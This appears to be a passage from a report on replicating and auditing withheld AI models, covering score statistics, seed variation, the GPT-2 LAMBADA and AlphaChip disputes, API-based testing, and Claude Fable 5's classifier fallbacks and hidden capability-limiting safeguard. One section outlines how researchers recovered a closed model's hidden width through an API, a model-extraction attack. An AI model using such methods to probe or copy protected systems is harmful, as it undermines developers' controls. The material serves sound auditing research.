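But guessing the missing details has become much cheaper. OpenAI estimated that a 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 in model fees per paper. At such prices, a researcher can have several agents implement the same description separately and compare the programs. Where the programs differ, the description is probably ambiguous, and the researcher can ask the authors about it before paying for serious training. An agent can also test each doubtful setting on a small model. Either method might have caught the misprinted formula in AlphaFold 3's supplement.

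Agents do not remove the other obstacles. ELF OpenGo would still need as many processor-hours, and programming cannot supply Flamingo's private web pages or the missing method for IsoDDE. An agent that tries hundreds of settings and keeps whichever comes closest to the published score may match it by chance or by fitting the test, so a researcher should choose the settings on separate data and report how many attempts the agent made. The researcher should also read the agent's logs, because the agent may find the original code online or remember it from training, and a copy would repeat any mistake in that code.

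## Judging whether a rebuilt model matches the original

A rebuilt model's scores almost never match the original's exactly. Part of the gap comes from the choice of test questions, because different questions would have given both models different scores. Part comes from randomness in training, since even the developer would have got a slightly different model by training the original again. The evaluation procedure can add more than either. Changes to the procedure alone have moved GPT-2's score on one test by over ten points.

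### The error in a test score

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95 per cent of the time, the score is within two standard errors of p. To compare two models, a replicator divides the gap between their scores by the standard error of that gap:

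z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If the models were equally good, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about one time in twenty.

*gpt2-124m-fineweb* is a copy of the smallest GPT-2, trained on one rented graphics card for about $6. Its developer published its scores beside OpenAI's. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores using the formula.

| Test | Questions | Rebuilt model (%) | GPT-2 (%) | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
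|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 29.66 | 29.55 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 62.68 | 62.8 | 1.59 | 0.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 45.41 | 43.8 | 1.44 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 25.26 | 22.4 | 1.76 | 1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 29.40 | 27.4 | 2.85 | 0.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 52.57 | 51.6 | 1.98 | 0.5 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 23.19 | 32.6 | 0.88 | 10.7 |

The rebuilt model and the original show no detectable difference on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending for a short description. On LAMBADA the rebuilt model is 9.4 points worse. That gap is 10.7 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions.

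The developer put the LAMBADA gap at 16 standard errors, counting the error in the rebuilt model's score but not the error in GPT-2's. The developer also claimed "a genuine edge" of 4.3 standard errors on ARC-Easy. That figure also omits the error in GPT-2's score, and it comes from a version of the rebuilt model with extra training in following instructions, which GPT-2 never had. Between the two base models, the edge is 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Seven independent tests of two equally good models have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one statistically significant gap.

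The formula assumes that the models answered different questions, but they answered the same ones, and some are easy for both. A replicator who has the individual answers can count the questions that only the rebuilt model got right (b) and those that only the original got right (c). When the two scores are close, the standard error of the gap is about √(b + c)/n, where n is the number of questions. Suppose both models score 30 per cent on 10,000 questions, and exactly one model is right on 2,000 of them. The standard error is then 0.45 points, compared with 0.65 from the cruder formula. Developers who withhold a model therefore have a good reason to publish its individual answers along with its total score.

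### Setting a margin in advance

A small z does not show that two models are equally good. On a test of 100 questions, scores of 30 and 40 per cent are just 1.5 standard errors apart, so a replicator could appear to match almost any model by choosing a small enough test.

To show a match, the replicator has to choose a margin, the largest gap that would still count as equal, before seeing the results. Someone who picks the margin afterwards can always find one that fits. The replicator then calculates a confidence interval for the gap and checks whether all of it falls within the margin. Statisticians usually use a 90 per cent interval, which amounts to testing each end at 5 per cent. For the HellaSwag scores, the interval runs from 0.95 points below GPT-2 to 1.17 points above. With a margin of two points, the models are equivalent on this test. With a margin of one point, the replicator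 can conclude only that the rebuilt model is not more than a point worse.

The acceptable margin between a rebuilt model and the original depends on the claim. A sensible choice is the gap between the original and the next smaller model in its family, since a rebuilt model that falls short by more than that has not gained the benefit of the larger size. The Brown University students' rebuilt GPT-2 would generally pass, because it scored between the 774-million-parameter version and the full model. On HellaSwag, even a two-point margin may be too generous for the smallest GPT-2. Guessing scores 25 per cent, and two points is nearly half of the model's lead over that.

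Another rebuild of the smallest GPT-2 shows that a model can match the original on HellaSwag and still do worse on another test. The blogger suzyahyah's rebuilt model scored 28.82 per cent on HellaSwag, against 28.7 for OpenAI's weights, but its perplexity on WikiText was worse, at 52.1 against 42.5. The blogger ran both models through the same program and limited both to 512 tokens of context, the most the rebuilt model had seen in training, so the evaluation procedure is unlikely to explain the WikiText gap. The blogger could not tell whether the data or the hyperparameters had caused it.

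### Training one design many times

A training program uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the text and apply dropout, and a starting number called the seed determines which ones it draws. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a GPT-2-style model twice with the same seed, on different machines more than a month apart, and the two sets of weights were identical to the last bit. The loss on unseen text was 3.692 with that seed, and 3.673 and 3.654 with two others. That spread of 0.038 is nearly three times the improvement Thomas had credited to gradient clipping, a technique for steadying training.

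From further runs, Thomas tentatively concluded that the starting weights mattered more than the later randomness, but each comparison had only three runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found almost no difference, using five runs of a 300-million-parameter model per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

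In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained and released 25 copies of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words, each with a different random seed. They distinguished claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it, which matters for any replication. On most tasks the original BERT's score fell within the range of the 25 copies, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. The team worked at Google and had the original code, but not the exact training text. They could not reproduce BERT exactly, so an outsider with only a description should not expect to do better.

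*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 training runs of the open Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Scores at each size were mostly close together, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in training loss and clearly worse results. A replicator who trained only one model at that size could have had a run like those two and wrongly concluded that the original paper's description was faulty. The jumps are visible in the loss curve, so a replicator should check it before blaming the description.

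Models with similar overall scores can give different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found about 0.5. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, two copies with that kappa pick the same option only about 62 per cent of the time. A rebuilt model can therefore support a claim about the original's accuracy but be a poor guide to its answer to a given question. Copies can differ far more on a skill that the main test doesn't measure. When researchers fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor"), their accuracy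 ranged from zero to about 66 per cent.

Models with billions of parameters still vary from seed to seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, though HellaSwag scores and perplexity on Wikipedia were fairly steady. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. Averages over many tasks are steadier than single scores, so a mismatch on the average is stronger evidence that a rebuilt model differs from the original than a mismatch on one task.

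Researchers disagree about whether training seeds or test questions add more uncertainty to a score, partly because they vary different things. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained the same recipe with several seeds and found a spread in scores roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret video, called the choice of questions the dominant source of uncertainty. But it ran one finished model three times, which measures the test's repeatability and not the variation between training runs.

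Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which covers both sources of variation. It is a form of the bootstrapping that Epoch AI used on the Chinchilla data, but it resamples both the trained models and the questions before recalculating the average score. When they compare against a single outside model, they treat that model's score as fixed.

That suits the question of whether the rebuilt design beats one particular model. If the question is whether the original could have come from the same procedure, the comparison must also allow for chance in the original's training. With k rebuilt models whose scores have a standard deviation s, the original should fall within t × s × √(1 + 1/k) of their average, where t allows for the small number of runs. Thomas's three runs had an average loss of 3.673 and a standard deviation of 0.019. For three runs t is 4.3, so the range is 0.094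 either side of the average, or 3.579 to 3.767. OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 scored 3.500 on the same text, well outside that range, so that version of Thomas's model did differ from the original. The range is wide because there were only three runs. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would make it about half as wide.

### How the procedure changed GPT-2's LAMBADA score

Radford and colleagues reported that the full GPT-2 correctly predicted the last word in 52.66 per cent of LAMBADA's passages, which come from novels. Many of its mistakes were words that could have continued the sentence but couldn't have ended it. The researchers then added a stop-word filter, which prevents the model from answering with very common words such as "the", and accuracy rose to 63.24 per cent. The results table in their paper lists the higher figure.

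The same table gives the smallest GPT-2 a score of 45.99 per cent. In *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, Hugging Face user david5819 ran the released weights through a standard testing program and got 32.56 per cent. The program and weights were probably fine, since the user matched an independently published GPT-2 score on ARC-Challenge to within 0.1 points. The filter most likely explains the gap. The full model's score in the table was calculated with the filter, so the small model's probably was too, and the standard program has no such filter.

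OpenAI had also changed the test. The original LAMBADA passages are in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, while OpenAI's version has ordinary capitals and punctuation, which suits a model trained on web pages, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Scoring programs can differ in whether they check the whole last word or only its last token, which is easier to get right.

With identical weights, the score moved by 13.4 points, more than the 9.4-point gap between the $6 rebuild and GPT-2. The significance test can't detect this error because it assumes that both models were scored on the same test. GPT-2's 32.6 per cent in that comparison matches david5819's result, which came from OpenAI's version without a filter. The rebuild's developer did not state which version produced the 23.19. Someone would need to run both sets of weights through the same program to tell whether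 the difference of 10.7 standard errors between the scores reflects a difference between the models.

The developer may still be right that the gap arises because the training text, FineWeb-Edu, contains almost no fiction, while LAMBADA consists of it. In that case the gap would reflect the choice of data, and a replicator could test that by training the same model on OpenWebText. Outsiders cannot rerun a withheld original model, so the published procedure has to be complete. If the original's score was obtained through an API, its developer may also have changed the model since then.

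### Lower loss and worse instruction-following

A rebuilt model can match the original on the main measure and still do worse at other tasks. Several of Thomas's rebuilt models had a lower loss than the smallest GPT-2 but followed instructions worse after further training on examples (fine-tuning). Thomas had a large language model score the models' answers to new instructions out of 100. The scores below are from after Thomas fixed the bug in the test program.

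| Model | Loss on web text | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 | 3.500 | 26.11 |
| Thomas's lowest-loss model | 3.419 | 18.12 |
| The same without added constants in attention | 3.420 | 20.72 |
| The same again, but trained with dropout | 3.477 | 16.98 |
| Model trained on FineWeb-Edu | 4.167 | 17.28 |

The AI judge's scores are noisy. At first Thomas had it mark each model separately, and it might score a wrong answer 5 out of 100 one time and 0 another. Thomas then changed the program to show the judge all the models' answers to a question together, in random order. Scores for unchanged answers still varied between runs, and Thomas treats differences of a point or two as noise. The eight-point gap between OpenAI's model and the lowest-loss rebuild is much larger.

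Repeated marking doesn't measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l*, compared two models with the same starting weights and settings, trained on different hardware. Over three rounds of marking, they averaged 18.65 and 11.91. After a bug fix, the gap was still 3.9 points. So a difference of several points between two models may not come from their design.

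OpenAI's small model nevertheless beat all 14 of Thomas's models in the repaired test. If it were another draw from the same group, it would come first about one time in 15. This calculation is rough because the 14 models differ in data and settings. Still, together with the 5.4-point lead over the runner-up, it makes luck an unlikely explanation.

The loss comparison was also less favourable to the rebuilt models than it looks. The test text came from FineWeb, the collection they had trained on, while OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on WebText. Thomas's models, with their separate vocabulary tables, were about a third larger than the smallest GPT-2. Thomas concluded that OpenAI's weights were better than their loss suggested, since the smaller model had nearly beaten the rebuilt ones on text from the collection they had trained on.

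Thomas has since looked for the cause in several places:

- **Length of fine-tuning.** The program's stopping rule gave OpenAI's models two passes through the examples and the others up to seven. Giving every model exactly four passes, or exactly seven, left OpenAI's in front.
- **Dropout in the original training.** The model trained with it scored lower than its counterpart without it. This is one run of each, so it is weak evidence.
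- **Quality of the training text.** The FineWeb-Edu models did far better at instructions than their high loss would suggest. But one trained on twice as much of that text did no better, and OpenAI's model also did well on ordinary web text, so quality is probably not the whole answer.
- **Amount of training.** GPT-2 probably trained on much more text than Thomas's 3.2 billion tokens.

To test the last explanation, Thomas trained one model on 6.4 billion different tokens and another on the usual 3.2 billion twice. Their losses fell to about 3.325. Thomas had recorded a 70 per cent chance that both would beat all the earlier rebuilt models at following instructions, but they did not. They scored 18.75 and 18.45, against 17.53 for the most similar earlier model, and their order reversed in a second round of marking. Thomas called the result inconclusive, which is fair, because OpenAI may have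 trained for about 420 billion tokens, far more than even the doubled amount. In August 2026 Thomas turned to the use of dropout during the fine-tuning itself.

The cause is still unknown. If the original model had been withheld, nobody would have noticed the puzzle, because an outsider would have seen the lower loss and reported a successful replication. That report would have been accurate about loss. Replicators should therefore name the measures on which a rebuilt model matches, and not assume that it also matches in what it can learn later.

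### The dispute over Google's chip-placement method

In June 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in *Nature* a program that arranges the parts of a computer chip. Engineers can spend months placing a chip's large blocks, called macros, which are mostly memory, so that the wires between components are short and uncrowded. Google's program places the macros one at a time and then receives a score for the layout. It learns to make better layouts by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. The team reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, and that Google had used it for its TPU processors.

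The main test chips were secret Google designs. In January 2022 the team published code as Circuit Training, but without the trained weights. Those weights were important because Google had pre-trained the program in *Nature* on earlier chip designs, and the paper reported that pre-training led to better layouts in less time.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an independent assessment in March 2023. They worked out missing parts of the method, built public test designs and compared Circuit Training with other methods. Circuit Training generally did worse than human experts and a commercial program, and often worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. The researchers also found that a better score on the measure Circuit Training learns from did not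 reliably lead to a better finished chip. Kahng's favourable commentary on the original paper, which *Nature* published at the time, was later retracted.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, gave their fullest answer in a November 2024 paper, *That Chip Has Sailed*. They mainly objected that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, so the program it tested had no earlier training on chips. They added that the team had used 26 processes to gather experience, compared with Google's 512, had used half as many graphics processors, and had stopped some runs too early. The test designs also used older manufacturing technology than Google's.

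The San Diego team defended training from scratch by pointing out that it had followed Google's public instructions for Circuit Training. The documentation included example results for training from scratch and a note that the pre-trained model could not be shared. Google's researchers replied that the public code had always allowed users to pre-train on their own designs.

The two sides were partly talking about different claims. The San Diego results are good evidence about Circuit Training as an outsider could run it in 2023. They are much weaker evidence about the pre-trained program in *Nature*, because the paper had reported that pre-training helps. But if the result depends on pre-training with secret designs, as Google's defence implies, nobody outside the company could have tested it fairly when *Nature* published it, and readers had to take the comparison with human experts on trust.

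In 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper to tell readers that it was looking into the criticism. It ended the inquiry in September 2024 without retracting the paper and published an addendum from the Google team. Google, which now called the method AlphaChip, also released a checkpoint pre-trained on 20 blocks from its TPUs. Outsiders could then start from Google's weights, though the team still advised them to pre-train on designs like their own.

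Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in late 2024 that the original paper had left out important details and used weak comparisons. Google's side pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. His employment is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it. In 2025 the San Diego team published an updated assessment that included pre-training and a stronger form of simulated annealing, and again found that conventional methods generally performed better.

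The new assessment makes skipped pre-training a less convincing excuse, and is fairly strong evidence against the claim that the method beats good conventional tools on chips in general. The narrower claim, that it beat Google's engineers on particular TPU blocks, is still untested because the blocks are secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it useful, but they could be using it only because it is convenient.

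### What a failed replication can show

When the original model cannot be run, how much a failed reproduction counts against a claim depends on how often the same person would fail to reproduce a true one. Raff's failure rate of 36.5 per cent gives a rough upper limit. Even if nearly all of Raff's failures involved true claims, a true claim failed little more than a third of the time, while a false one should almost always fail. A failure is then about 2.7 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. It should lower someone's confidence in the claim from 80 per cent to about 59 per cent, which is far from refuting it.

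A failed replication is stronger evidence against a claim when the attempt was more careful. Suppose the replicator has checked the code against a small released model, trained several seeds, used the paper's own test procedure and got answers about the missing settings, so that a true claim would fail to replicate only one time in ten. The same failure then lowers 80 per cent confidence to about 29 per cent. By contrast, Raff never replicated a paper that needed a cluster, so another failure by Raff on such a paper would be almost no evidence about whether the paper was right.

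A competent but failed attempt to rebuild a model counts directly against claims that don't depend on the hidden model. One example is a developer's claim that its description is sufficient for others to rebuild the system, as Google said of its breast-cancer model. Other examples are claims that a method works for anyone who uses it, or that it beats a rival program that outsiders can run themselves. A failure is weakest as evidence against a single reported score, because a different learning rate or an unlucky seed could explain the shortfall. The developer can narrow down such explanations with little effort by running the replicator's test on the original weights and publishing the result, which is how Leahy learned that his model was far behind GPT-2.

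## Testing a withheld model through limited access

A rebuilt model can't show what the original does with a particular prompt, or whether the original's safety filters work. To find out, an outsider needs some access to the original. Developers can give this access in five main forms, which the table lists roughly in order of how much each lets an outsider verify.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What the developer still controls |
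|---|---|---|
| Published samples | Properties of the text the developer chose to generate | Prompts, settings and selection |
| Public API | Behaviour on the outsider's own prompts | What happens between prompt and answer |
| API with output probabilities | Also the model's confidence, and perplexity if the API scores supplied text | The same |
| Partner access under agreement | Sometimes behaviour without filters or after more training | Who gets access, and often what they publish |
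| Work on the weights at the developer's premises | Published scores and inner mechanisms | The computers, and which weights it provides |

### The text OpenAI generated with GPT-2

In May 2019, OpenAI published random samples of GPT-2's output, including text from the two sizes it was still withholding. It released 250,000 samples for each size and sampling setting, along with 250,000 documents from WebText's test set for comparison. There were two settings: one picked each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the other, known as top-k 40, limited the choice to the 40 most likely tokens.

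With these samples, outsiders could test how closely GPT-2's writing resembled human writing. Solaiman and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based only on words and pairs of words, to separate generated text from WebText. On an even mix of the two, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the full one. For text generated with top-k 40 sampling, the figures were 97 and 93 per cent. The larger model's text was harder to detect, as OpenAI had expected.

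Such a test can only set a minimum on how much generated text differs from human text. On an even mix of the two, a classifier with accuracy a flags generated text more often than human text by 2a − 1, which is 48 percentage points at the simple classifier's 74 per cent accuracy. In November OpenAI released a stronger classifier with about 95 per cent accuracy on the full GPT-2 model's text, a difference of 90 points, so the simple classifier had missed much of what distinguished GPT-2's writing.

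Samples can also put an upper limit on how common a behaviour is. If it appears in none of n random samples, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 250,000 samples, that is roughly one in 83,000. But that limit applies only to text generated in the same way. OpenAI generated its samples without user prompts, so they are weak evidence of what the model would write if asked for propaganda.

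In May, outsiders had to trust OpenAI about which model had produced the samples. Since the full release in November, anyone has been able to check by running the top-k samples through the weights. Almost every token should be among the 40 most likely at that point under the model.

### What a public API can support

With a public API, outsiders can choose their own prompts but see only what the API returns. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which scientific conclusions this access can support. It defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it in some hidden way and returns text. It describes three problems with studying such a model.

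A test result is informative about a model's later behaviour only if the model's name still refers to the same system. Developers update their models, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old ones. In one comparison, accuracy at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model's score could therefore fall sharply because its usual answer changed from "prime" to "not prime", even if it had become no worse at distinguishing primes from other numbers. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

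Michaelov and colleagues use the term "credit-assignment problem" for the difficulty of knowing which part of a system produced a result. An API may add hidden instructions to the prompt, search the web, filter the answer or pass the question to another model. If one product beats another at arithmetic, the reason may be a better language model or access to a calculator.

Access that returns only text, without the model's probabilities, often can't answer a researcher's question. To test whether a model has a sense of the physical world, a researcher might give it a story about a camper who forgets a pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead, then measure whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Asking the model which word makes more sense would instead test how well it answers questions about language, which favours larger models with more training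 in following instructions.

The table gives their conclusions in simplified form.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check, such as a mathematical proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version is fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the version is fixed and the rest of the system is known | Yes |
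| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain its inner mechanisms | No | Sometimes, though this may also need the data or training code |

To solve the versioning problem, a developer would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time and give credible assurances that they had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that did all this. They advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and think reviewers may reject papers that draw unjustified conclusions from closed models.

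That is reasonable for research meant to reach lasting conclusions about language models, but stricter than necessary for checking a developer's claim about its product. If a company advertises a score for a service it sells, the filters and hidden instructions are part of the product. An outsider can test that service and report the result for that date. Michaelov and colleagues allow for this, provided the researcher doesn't try to explain the result.

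Published weights let researchers be sure which version of a model they are testing only if they run those weights themselves. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, chose four open-weight models so that others could repeat the study, but queried them through commercial services. Hung sent some early queries to a different service from the rest and accessed one model under a name ending in "latest", which can point to a new version at any time.

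### What output probabilities add

Calculating perplexity requires the probability the model gave to each actual next word, which an API may omit if it returns probabilities for only the few most likely words. OpenAI's original API for GPT-3 could return the probability of a word the user chose. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model that had offered this since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a 2021 model from AI21 Labs. Outsiders therefore can't directly check perplexity scores like those in the GPT-2 paper for most of today's closed models.

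A tester can also use probabilities to work out part of the architecture. A language model's last step turns a list of d numbers, where d is its width, into a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. The lists of V scores can therefore vary in only d independent directions, however many prompts the tester tries. The tester can find the width by collecting more than d of these lists and counting the independent directions. In 2024 researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions did this through OpenAI's API and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small models, at a cost of less than $20. They recovered the scores using a feature that makes chosen tokens more likely. OpenAI restricted the feature after they reported the method, which protected its models from copying but also removed one of the few ways to check a hidden model's size.

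### Testing which model an API serves

A company that runs a model for others can save money by serving a compressed version or a smaller model under the same name. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin at Stanford proposed a test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and compares them using a measure of similarity, such as the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. The test statistic is

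MMD² = (average similarity among API answers) + (average similarity among reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups of answers should be close to zero if both come from the same model. The tester shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the MMD each time to find out how large a value chance could produce. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time. The Stanford researchers tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights.

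The test is weaker against a service that substitutes another model only some of the time. If a share q of the answers comes from the substitute, MMD² shrinks to q² times its value under full substitution. Replacing one answer in ten therefore reduces MMD² to a hundredth of that value, and the tester needs far more answers to detect the substitution.

No trusted copy of a withheld model exists outside the developer, but an outsider can save its answers to a set of prompts and repeat the prompts a month later, which shows whether the system has changed. The developer can also publish reference samples, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. But if the developer supplies both the samples and the API, a match between them can't show that the same weights produced the scores in the developer's paper. Showing that takes cryptographic or hardware-based assurance.

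### OpenAI's partners in 2019

OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger GPT-2 models before releasing them. Some received the models under a legal agreement, some used a secure interface for generating text, and some may have had both. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at possible use by extremists. The University of Oregon was to test for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was to study the detection of generated text after further training. OpenAI's November 2019 report included appendices with results from only Cornell and Middlebury.

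In the earlier of their two main studies, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, a non-profit organisation, had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and kept the most readable of its attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75 per cent, about the same as real articles. These figures measure the model's output after human selection, so they don't show how often the model fails.

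In the follow-up, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. About 200 people per model, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into the ten-point credibility scores that OpenAI cited when it released the full model. The small difference between the two largest models' scores was not statistically significant.

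Kreps and McCain also suggested that the full model's best stories were better. Nineteen readers gave its stories perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. But with 200 readers per model, that gap is only 0.9 standard errors and could easily be luck. Every story began from the first sentence of the same article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For that story, the study supports OpenAI's claim of a small improvement, but it gives little evidence of how the models would compare on a local crime or a health scare.

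Although Cornell was a partner, it had readers judge texts that OpenAI had generated, so the judgements were independent but the choice of text was not. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. In a sample they called small, the output took on the vocabulary and arguments of each ideology, and Grover's detector became much worse at recognising it as machine-written. Researchers cannot run this kind of test if a developer offers only a text API, but anyone who obtained the weights could do the same training.

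Solaiman and colleagues described the choice of partners as the result of extensive negotiation with candidates, and thanked those who had discussed the terms without joining. OpenAI decided whom to admit. Its standard agreement set these conditions:

- The partner could use the model only for purposes approved in advance, and had to report on its work every four weeks.
- It had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher.
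- It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.
- Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. This protected the partners, but OpenAI decided what counted as a safety problem, and readers couldn't know whether it had refused anything. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-authored the report in which OpenAI explained its release. These arrangements made them less independent than researchers who could publish without permission, though they don't show that the researchers softened their findings, and Middlebury's were unflattering.

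### Working on the weights at the developer's premises

If visiting researchers can use the weights on the developer's computers, they can rerun the published tests, examine how the model works internally and train a copy further. In 2024 Stephen Casper at MIT and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need this kind of access, and that a developer can provide it in a secure room or through a controlled remote connection without releasing the weights.

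Software for studying a model remotely already exists. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which lets researchers study the internal states of large open-weight models running on its computers. They knew of no developer that offered the same for a closed model. A developer may reasonably worry that such access would help someone copy its model, but the developer could limit the number of queries and check what data leaves its computers.

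Visitors still depend on the developer to give them the right weights. They can reduce this dependence by generating a set of answers on site and later using the Stanford test to compare them with answers from the public API. They should also record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, so that a later visitor can check that the file is the same.

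### Claude Fable 5

The credit-assignment problem became very visible on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic limited to selected partners. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

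Benchmarks contain more science and security questions than ordinary conversations do. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release with Anthropic's cooperation. It found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8 per cent of the tasks in place of Fable 5. The company included those answers in Fable 5's overall score of 64.9, the highest it had recorded at the time.

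On the API, a flagged request returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), an evaluation page from another testing company, reports many refusals on biology and security questions, so Vals ran its tests with the fallback on. Fable 5 then scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Vals also published scores that counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. With refusals counted this way, the GPQA Diamond score fell to 55.56 per cent, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

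Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered has to be inferred from the two scores. The difference of 37.62 points must come from correct answers by Opus 4.8, which supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.62 per cent of the questions. It refused at most 44.44 per cent, because it answered 55.56 per cent correctly. Its accuracy on the rest was therefore between 89 and 100 per cent. But those questions probably included a larger share of physics than the full test, because the classifiers targeted biology and chemistry.

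The effect on other scores was often small. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, which combines several tests of practical work, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. A tester who looked only at the combined score could have missed the problem.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks Fable 5 handled alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone, close to the 23.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With all tasks included, it passed 22.0 per cent, against 24.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. Separating the tasks took some work because Anthropic's coding program recorded model changes in a separate log, not in the answer.

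ARC Prize, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, did not run its official test on Fable 5. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, but ARC Prize requires developers to keep no data from its tests, so that its unpublished puzzles stay secret. ARC Prize could have run the puzzles on its own computers if it had been able to download the model.

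Anthropic had also added a safeguard that testers could not see. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original description of measures to make Fable 5 less effective at developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. A researcher measuring the model's skill at AI research could have been in that share and seen only a disappointing score. After the release, Anthropic changed the safeguard to a visible switch to Opus 4.8 and revised the model's system card, its official description of tests and safeguards, to match.

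### What changed in later versions of Fable

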